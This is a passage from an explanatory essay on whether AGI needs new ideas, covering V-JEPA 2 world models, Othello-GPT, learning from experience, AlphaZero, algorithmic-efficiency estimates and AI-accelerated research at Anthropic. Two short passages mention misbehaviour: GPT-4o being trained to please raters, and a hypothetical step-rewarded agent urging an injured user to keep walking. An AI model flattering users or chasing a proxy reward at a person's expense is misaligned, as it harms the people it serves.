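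These videos don't record which actions caused what, so the team froze the encoder and trained a new predictor of about 300 million parameters on less than 62 hours of robot-arm video, paired with the arm's movements. Given the current frame and a movement, the predictor estimates the representation of the next frame. To control an arm with the combined system, V-JEPA 2-AC, a person supplies a picture of the goal. The planner considers 800 possible movements, predicts the result of each and measures its distance from the goal picture's representation. It narrows the search around the best ones and repeats this ten times. The arm makes one movement, and the planner starts again from the new camera image.

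Meta tested the system in two laboratories that had contributed no training data. The table compares its success rates with those of Octo, a model that imitates recorded robot movements. Octo had trained on over a million recordings from various robots and then on the same collection of arm videos.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Move the gripper to a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
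| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

Each figure comes from 20 trials, so a measured rate of 65% could reflect a true rate anywhere from about 40% to 85%. V-JEPA 2-AC was still clearly better with the cup. It also chose each movement in 16 seconds, while a planner built on Cosmos, Nvidia's video-generating model, took 4 minutes and considered a tenth as many options. This supports LeCun's view that predicting every pixel wastes computing power when the goal is control.

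The results provide much less evidence about long-range planning. In the timed runs, the planner looked only one movement ahead, and each movement was limited to about 13 centimetres. For the pick-and-place tasks, people supplied two intermediate pictures, one of the arm grasping the object and one of the object near its destination. People had therefore done the planning the task required, which may be why the arm succeeded more often at placing the box than at simply grasping it. The team also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well.

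JEPAs accumulate errors too. Assran and colleagues report that predictions get less accurate the further ahead the model predicts. *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (2026) derives a bound on the planning error over T steps of about T times the one-step error. LeCun's formula for language models also grows roughly in proportion to length while errors are rare. At e = 0.001, the chance of an error is about 1% over 10 tokens and 2% over 20. Compounding errors are therefore no reason to prefer a JEPA to a language model. V-JEPA 2-AC limits them by observing the world again after each movement, much as a coding agent catches mistakes by running its program.

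### AMI Labs and later JEPA research

LeCun's company, AMI Labs, has raised $1.03 billion, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). The article also reports that preprints from his circle in May showed current models to be brittle. AMI aims to build world models for general planning, including office work. Such a model might break a goal like entering a new market into steps and predict the effect of each. AMI co-founder Michael Rabbat, who also worked on V-JEPA 2, has said the company is still researching and building. Okaz's *مليارات.. تطارد «الذكاء المكاني»*, a Saudi report based on TechCrunch's, adds that he gave no product plans or timetable.

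Two papers from October 2026 address V-JEPA 2's weakness at long tasks. *H-JEPA* (2026), whose authors include LeCun and Rabbat, stacks several JEPAs. The higher ones predict further ahead and discard details that change too fast to forecast. According to TuttoTech's *Meta, l'IA che prevede il mondo* (2026), the top level plans toward the final goal, and its predictions become intermediate goals for the level below. If this works on a real robot, people would no longer need to supply pictures of the intermediate goals. So far the hierarchy has planned better than a single JEPA while using less computation, but the researchers have tested its robot plans only by comparing them with recorded video. They say the next step is to control a physical robot.

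Balestriero's system combines a JEPA with a network that proposes actions. It improved on the success rates of earlier JEPAs, from 28.6% to 89.7% on tasks involving a lot of physical contact and from 10.9% to 46.2% on long tasks. Progress is fast, but the best success rate on long tasks is still below 50%.

Others are building world models by generating scenes, an approach LeCun considers wasteful. World Labs, led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, offers Marble, a model that creates environments people can explore. Google DeepMind announced in early 2025 that it would build very large generative models that simulate the world. Generative models can produce convincing scenes, but a robot also needs to know which of its movements would produce a particular scene.

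### World models inside language models

The standard reply to LeCun is that predicting text well may require a model of whatever the text describes. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues tested this with the board game Othello. They trained a small GPT-style network on about 20 million randomly generated games, written only as lists of moves. The network never saw a board or the rules, but only about 0.01% of its top predictions for the next move were illegal.

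A memorised set of move patterns might explain that, so the team looked for a representation of the board inside the network. They trained a probe, a small second program, to read the state of each square from the network's internal activity. It was wrong about 1.7% of the time, compared with 26% for a probe on an untrained network. When they altered the internal activity to change the colour of a disc, the network's predictions shifted to the moves that would be legal on the altered board, so the network was using its representation of the board to choose moves.

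This result refutes the claim that next-token prediction cannot produce a world model, but it is weak evidence of how good such models are in worlds larger than a 64-square board. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa et al., 2024) describes a similar network trained on taxi routes in New York. The network gave valid directions almost every time, but it often failed when forced to take detours, because the street map it had learned contained errors that rarely affected ordinary trips.

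GPT-6 Astra's play in the ARC-AGI-3 maze game is harder to reconcile with LeCun's view, because the program it wrote to predict the patrols was an explicit world model, built during a single session. But the model received the game as text, one turn at a time, so the result does little to weaken LeCun's argument about physical understanding.

A world model and a language model can also work together. Assran and colleagues connected V-JEPA 2's encoder to a language model, and the combined system outperformed other models of its size on several tests of answering questions about videos. If such combinations work well at scale, LeCun could be right that text alone is insufficient but wrong that language models are a dead end.

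### Learning from experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) object that large language models depend heavily on human knowledge in the form of text. They argue that the next advances will come from systems that generate their own data by acting and observing the results. Rich Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" had argued that general methods with a lot of computing power beat methods built on human insight (The Decoder, *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*), and many people read it as an argument for bigger language models.

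They give two main reasons. The first is that developers have used, or soon will use, most of the human data good enough to improve a strong model, and that progress from such data is visibly slowing. This premise has held up poorly, given how quickly OpenAI's and Anthropic's pretraining loss fell in 2026. The second is that imitation limits a system to what people already know. A system trained on the thinking of 300 years ago would reason about physics in Newton's terms, and more reading from that period would not lead it to quantum mechanics, which took experiments to discover.

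Silver and Sutton therefore want agents to learn from grounded rewards, which come from the results of their actions. In RLHF, a person judges an answer before anybody acts on it. An expert judging cake recipes, for example, might reject an unusual but excellent one, whereas a grounded reward would come from people who ate the cake. Silver and Sutton also want agents to learn continually over months or years, and to plan with a world model that they keep correcting. LeCun also wants agents to plan with a world model, though he puts learning from observation first.

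### Why AlphaZero worked

Their main precedent is AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. For each position, its network estimates the probability p of choosing each legal move and the expected result v, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. A search then uses the rules to look ahead along promising lines and produces improved move probabilities, π. After the game, which ends with the result z, the training program lowers

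loss = (z − v)² − Σ π ln p

DeepMind's full formula also includes a small penalty on large weights. If the network predicted a result of 0.2 and then won, the first term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. If it gave two moves 0.5 each and the search preferred 0.7 and 0.3, the second term is 0.69. The search usually finds better moves than the network alone, so it gives the network slightly better moves to learn from. DeepMind reported that AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in about nine hours of training. AlphaZero then won 155 of 1,000 games against Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional chess programs, and lost 6.

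AlphaZero's self-play worked because the rules of chess are a perfect world model that takes very little compute to run, and each game ends with an undisputed result. Playing itself also meant that AlphaZero always had an opponent at a suitable level. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that such systems did not move beyond simulators to open-ended problems, which have many possible rewards, most of them poorly defined.

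Real outcomes arrive slowly. An agent that runs marketing campaigns and sees the profit after three months gets four results a year. Getting 44 million results in one year would take 11 million copies running in parallel. Waymo's driving software has covered more than 200 million real miles and billions of simulated ones, according to Transformer, and still makes mistakes that a person would not. A better world model could reduce the number of real trials needed, so the two research programmes may need each other.

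The harder problem is choosing the reward. Silver and Sutton suggest that a network could combine measurements such as heart rate, sleep and steps into a reward that suits a user's goal, such as getting fit, and adjust the combination when the user gives feedback. *Experience Is More Than Reward*, a blog post, objects that they don't explain which measurements should count, or what to do when two conflict. An agent rewarded for steps might urge a user with an injured knee to keep walking. Feedback would correct this only if the user noticed the harm, and OpenAI's use of thumbs-up ratings to train GPT-4o shows that people sometimes reward a system for pleasing them.

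Much of the original proposal is now ordinary practice. Silver and Sutton counted DeepSeek's reinforcement learning as an early case of learning from experience, and the leading language models now train this way on mathematics and code. Their disagreement with the large laboratories is therefore narrower than it looks, and is about whether experience can replace human text as the foundation and whether it can work where no program checks the result.

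Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is betting that it can. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that the London company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, Europe's largest seed round, at a valuation of $5 billion. The company later recruited four of Silver's former DeepMind colleagues, three of whom had worked with him on AlphaStar, which beat top players at the video game StarCraft II. Adshead (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*, describes the company's aim as building reinforcement-learning "superlearners".

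AlphaStar is a less encouraging precedent than AlphaZero, because DeepMind first trained it to imitate recordings of human games. StarCraft has hidden information and far more possible moves than chess, and learning from scratch was much harder. Nobody has yet shown publicly that a system can start without human data and become competent at a broad range of real work.

### Neural networks combined with exact rules

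Gary Marcus thinks the missing advance is symbolic reasoning, which means applying explicit rules to symbols, as a calculator or a logic program does. A neural network can learn from messy examples but may apply a rule unreliably to cases unlike its training data. A calculator multiplies 20-digit numbers as reliably as 2-digit ones, but it can't learn multiplication from examples. Marcus wants hybrid systems that can both learn from examples and apply rules reliably.

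Relying on rules alone has failed before. Transformer describes researchers in the 1970s who asked doctors how they recognised bacterial infections and wrote hundreds of if-then rules from the answers. The program lacked whatever the doctors could not put into words.

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof shows how a hybrid can work. A neural network proposes steps in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs, and Lean accepts a step only if it follows from the ones before. According to Silver and Sutton, AlphaProof began with about 100,000 proofs written by people and generated 100 million more through reinforcement learning. It solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Together with AlphaGeometry 2, a geometry program, it scored 28 out of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. People had to translate the problems into Lean first, and some took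 up to three days to solve.

Lean's check is much stronger than a test of the final answer, because a proof that passes is correct even if the network found it by luck. But Lean can't check whether the translation matches the original question, or whether a theorem is worth proving. Nobody can write down the rules that make a legal strategy or a diagnosis correct, which was also the problem with the doctors' rules.

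Language models have since reached strong results in mathematics without a proof checker built into the network, so a hybrid design is not essential there. But many of the best systems use exact tools, such as the code that Astra ran in the maze game, and Marcus can reasonably count these systems as hybrids. Supporters of scaling can reply that a larger and better-trained network learned to write the programs it needed, without developers building in the rules.

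## Measured algorithmic progress and the odds of a breakthrough

Nobody can say beforehand which ideas, such as continual learning or world models, will work, but researchers can measure how much past ideas helped. Estimates of how fast better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance range from about twofold to about ninefold a year. Most improvements were small, and a few were very large.

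### How to measure algorithmic efficiency

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by comparing how much compute older and newer training methods need to reach the same performance. The less compute a method needs, the more efficient it is. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) made this comparison for image recognition. Matching AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012, took 1/44 as much compute by 2019, which means the compute needed fell by a factor of 1.7 each year.

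For language models, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected the results of about 230 models from 2012 to 2023 on standard text collections and estimated the trend statistically. They began with DeepMind's formula for the loss and assumed that better methods act like extra parameters and extra text:

effective N = N × 2^(t/T_N)

effective D = D × 2^(t/T_D)

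N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and t is the time that has passed. T_N is the time it takes for better methods to double the value of a parameter, and T_D is the same for a token. Compute is about 6 × N × D, so effective compute doubles in a time T given by

1/T = 1/T_N + 1/T_D

If the value of a token doubled every 12 months and the value of a parameter every 24, effective compute would double every 8 months, and developers would need 2.8 times less compute each year to reach the same loss. Ho and colleagues estimated that effective compute doubled every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months.

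This rate implies that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023. Physical compute grew about a millionfold over the same years, so effective compute grew about 22 billion times. That is roughly ten tenfold increases, six of them from physical compute. But no pair of models in the data shows even a 10,000-fold reduction. Developers also adopted new methods and used more compute at the same time, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

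### Combining chips, budgets and methods

Hernandez and Brown point out that gains from hardware and from methods multiply. Suppose chips deliver twice as much computing per dollar every two years, the pace of Moore's law, better methods halve the compute needed every eight months, and a developer raises its training budget eightfold over two years. The developer's physical compute then grows 16 times in those two years, about the historical rate. The last column of the table uses DeepMind's 2022 constants.

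| What improves over two years | Gain in effective compute | Avoidable loss removed |
|---|---|---|
| Methods only | 8 times | 28% |
| Methods and chips, on the same budget | 16 times | 35% |
| Methods, chips and an eightfold budget | 128 times | 53% |

A developer that only wanted to match an older model two years later would pay a sixteenth as much, so a $100 million training run would cost about $6 million.

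### Wider estimates from 2025

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured efficiency with benchmark scores instead of loss. They placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, using the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, and then worked out how much of the improvement compute could explain. Within three families of Meta's Llama models, each made up of models that differ in size but share a training recipe, a tenfold increase in compute raised capability by about 0.39 points on average. The leading models gained about 0.30 points a year beyond what their compute explained. Better methods therefore had the same effect as multiplying compute by about 6 each year (0.30 ÷ 0.39 = 0.77 tenfold increases).

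This result depends heavily on the Llama slope. The Llama 2 family alone gives 4 times a year, the Llama 3.1 family gives 20, and the full range is 1 to 50. When the team followed the most efficient models instead of the most capable, the central estimate was 9 times a year, with a range of 3 to 40. The 2025 figures are probably higher than the 2024 one partly because post-training and reasoning raise benchmark scores without lowering the loss.

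### Gains that appear only at large scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They started with a small modern transformer, swapped individual components for older ones, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the changes affected efficiency by less than a factor of two. Together, the improvements made the modern transformer 7.9 times as efficient as a long short-term memory network (LSTM), the type of network that transformers replaced. Multiplying the separate effects would have predicted a factor of 21.7. With outside estimates for better data, better tokenizers and mixture of experts (a design that uses only part of the network for each token), the total gain was about 76-fold.

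The team then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute to reach one loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extending the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the paper's figure for a notable model of 2023, puts the gap at 352 times. DeepMind's better split between parameters and text contributes a further factor of 3.7, and everything else a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, these give an efficiency gain of 3,360 times, equivalent to improving by a factor of about 2.1 each year. The transformer and DeepMind's split account for 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale.

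| Estimate | What stays fixed | Compute saved per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image-recognition score | 1.7 times | |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Loss | 2.8 times | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, most capable models | Benchmark scores | 6 times | 1 to 50 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, most efficient models | Benchmark scores | 9 times | 3 to 40 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Loss, extended from small models | 2.1 times | |

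The 352-fold figure is fragile because it extrapolates from small experiments across several tenfold increases in compute. Researchers have spent years tuning transformers but far less time learning how to scale LSTMs, and poor tuning can distort a measured slope, as OpenAI's 2020 scaling laws showed. Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the slopes by 25% in either direction and found that the two large changes still explained most of the gain. They did not test data selection, but Patel and Han found that better text has saved more compute than better models, which suggests that data could account for part of the remaining gap with the 22,000-fold estimate.

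The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers. The efficiency advantage of these models grows by about 63% a year compared with an LSTM, but stays at a factor of two compared with an ordinary transformer. Measurements against an old baseline could therefore show exponential progress during years in which nobody discovered anything.

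### Lower constants, steeper slopes and new curves

In the simplified scaling law L = E + K/C^c, where C is the compute, an improvement that lowers K saves the same factor of compute at every scale. Mixture of experts, which saves a factor of about two, and most of the changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested seem to be improvements of this kind.

An improvement that raises c, the slope, becomes more valuable as compute grows. Suppose an old method has a slope of 0.10, a new one has 0.15, and the two give the same loss at some budget. At 100 times that budget, the old method would need 10 times as much compute to match the new one, and at 10,000 times the budget it would need 100 times as much. At a hundredth of the budget, the new method does only as well as the old one would with a tenth of the compute, so a researcher who tried it only on small models would probably drop it. The transformer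 appears to have been this kind of improvement over the LSTM. In 2024, Ho and colleagues put its advantage at only about 7 times, but their formula used the same slope for both types of network.

Reasoning training gave developers two more things to scale, RL compute and inference compute, without changing the pretraining loss. By one estimate that Gundlach and colleagues cite, it improved models about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have, at a higher cost per answer. Trends don't predict such changes well. Ho and colleagues found in 2025 that a forecast made in September 2024, just before o1, would have been too low for the following year.

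Even if pretraining needed less compute or improved models faster with scale, that might not be enough for AGI, because some ability might not emerge at any affordable scale. The clearest candidate is the ability to form lasting memories after release, which larger models have shown no sign of acquiring without new mechanisms.

### How many advances are missing

Demis Hassabis estimates that AGI still needs one or two advances. In early 2025, however, he named at least four gaps: long-term memory, hierarchical planning, consistent performance across tasks, and the ability to invent scientific conjectures instead of only proving them. Both statements can be true if a single advance would close several of the gaps, but nobody knows whether one would.

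In March 2026, Sam Altman said "I bet there is another new architecture to find", one as great an improvement as transformers were over LSTMs. Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, contrasts this with Altman's claim fourteen months earlier that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. The headline goes further than Altman did, because he bet that a better architecture exists, not that AGI depends on it. He was still betting on a large improvement. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, switching from LSTMs to transformers was equivalent to using hundreds of times the compute at 2023 scale.

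In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of respondents doubted that scaling up current approaches would be enough for AGI. That majority could include both people who think one modest improvement is missing and people who reject neural networks as the foundation for AGI. The survey was also conducted before AI systems reached their 2026 abilities.

Stanford's AI100 panel, twelve experts led by Michael Wooldridge of Oxford, reported in November 2026 that scaling was running short of new high-quality data and that compute for the largest models cost too much. The panel expects the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason, according to *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026). Developers were already pursuing most of these, so the shift the panel predicts does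 not necessarily depend on an unknown idea.

None of these opinions includes a method for counting the missing ideas. The executives have products to sell and investors to reassure, and academics who favour other approaches also have a stake in the answer.

### Estimating the wait from past advances

Scott Alexander offers a way to estimate how long the next advance might take. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, he answers people who think AGI needs a new paradigm and must therefore be far away. He dates modern deep learning to 2010 and the transformer to 2017, and applies Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something which has lasted s years so far will probably last about s more. In the form that matches his numbers, the chance that the next comparable advance arrives within t years is

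t ÷ (t + s)

The transformer is nine years old, so there is a 50% chance of an equally large advance within nine years and a 25% chance within three. For an advance as big as deep learning, which is sixteen years old, there is a 25% chance within about five years. These dates are close to many AGI forecasts by people who think language models alone will be enough.

The same rule gives a 25% chance that the next advance as big as the transformer takes more than 27 years. The rule supports Alexander's main claim that needing a new paradigm is no reason to dismiss AGI in the near future, but it does not show that the advance will come soon.

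The result depends heavily on the starting point. Alexander's list also includes the multi-layer perceptron of 1967, an early network with several layers. If the missing idea has to be as fundamental as that, s is 59 and the 25% point is about 20 years away. The rule also does badly just after an advance. In 1968, it would have given a 98% chance that the next advance on the list would come before 2010. In 1990, it would have given even odds of an advance by 2013, which was a good forecast.

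A new paradigm also might not supply what is missing. RLHF and reasoning are both on Alexander's list, but neither gave models lasting memory. If AGI needs two advances, each with an independent 25% chance of arriving within three years, the chance of getting both in that time is about 6%.

Alexander considers two further objections. The first is that later ideas may be harder to find. He replies that fields also attract more researchers, which has usually kept the gaps between advances about constant, and that AI itself will soon contribute to the research. The second is that a new paradigm might take years to develop, as the transformer did before ChatGPT. He thinks most of that time was spent scaling up, and developers already have the chips. This reply is weaker if the next advance has a steeper scaling slope, because it may look unimpressive until somebody pays for a large test and learns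 to tune it. Alexander himself expects companies to avoid the risk of pursuing new paradigms while language models keep improving.

### Whether AI will find the next advance

Jakub Pachocki expects an "avalanche" of AI-made pretraining advances, possibly as soon as 2027, because OpenAI's models have suddenly succeeded in mathematics. He adds that deep learning researchers have often missed simple insights for years, so there should be some left to find. He concedes that deep learning relies more on experiments than mathematics does. A reader or a proof checker can verify a proof, but testing a new training method takes chips, and a lot of them if the method helps only at scale.

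Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much compute such experiments have taken. He listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with the compute used to develop each. Half would have been possible with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, or on eight H100 chips. Among innovations that took significant resources, the compute required doubled every year. AI agents with modest hardware could therefore find many useful ideas. But Barnett counts every innovation equally, and Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the measured gain came from two, so most of the ideas agents found this way could bring only small savings.

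METR's report of 5 November 2026 is the best outside evidence on how much AI already speeds up this work. It followed an investigation inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI but stressed that this share is very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

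The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate general improvement. METR also noted that the earlier rate may have been unusually low. Outsiders cannot check the reasoning. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including its analysis of bottlenecks. METR saw no serious obstacle to another year of progress but said its view of the obstacles had changed several times during the work.

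Staff estimates are much higher. In informal polls, Anthropic employees said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, which METR treated as very weak evidence. Anthropic also reported that its staff merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa of METR, in a personal capacity, has examined what this implies for research speed. If researchers spent half their time on work other than coding and could use code only in fixed proportion to that work, even instantaneous coding would at most double their output of code. An eightfold rise means that they are using more code per unit of other work, or producing code that adds little, rather than doing research eight times as fast.

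In an index Anthropic published in September, Claude models rated Claude as leading 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. thezvi quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of this data, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. Leading a project doesn't necessarily mean contributing its most important ideas, however, and Anthropic's Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), summarises METR as concluding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

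In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), Ramez Naam doubts that even full automation would lead to runaway progress. He argues that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself, because ideas get harder to find and keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources.

A simple model shows what this means. Suppose each gain in AI makes research productive enough to add a further gain r times as large, which adds another r times as large as that, and so on. The total is

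1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − r)

times the original gain, as long as r is below 1. At r = 0.5, AI's help doubles progress and then adds nothing more. At r = 1 or above, the sum has no limit. If the loop needs r = 1 to sustain itself, Naam's figure puts r between 0.1 and 0.2 today, enough to add 11% to 25% to progress.

METR's results suggest a stronger loop. Overall, it estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice the old rate, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. If 80% of the increase comes from AI, r is about 0.44, with a range from 0.19 to 0.62. The bottom of that range agrees with Naam, and even the top is below 1. But r would rise if AI took over more of the research, and fall if each new idea became harder to find or needed a larger experiment to test.
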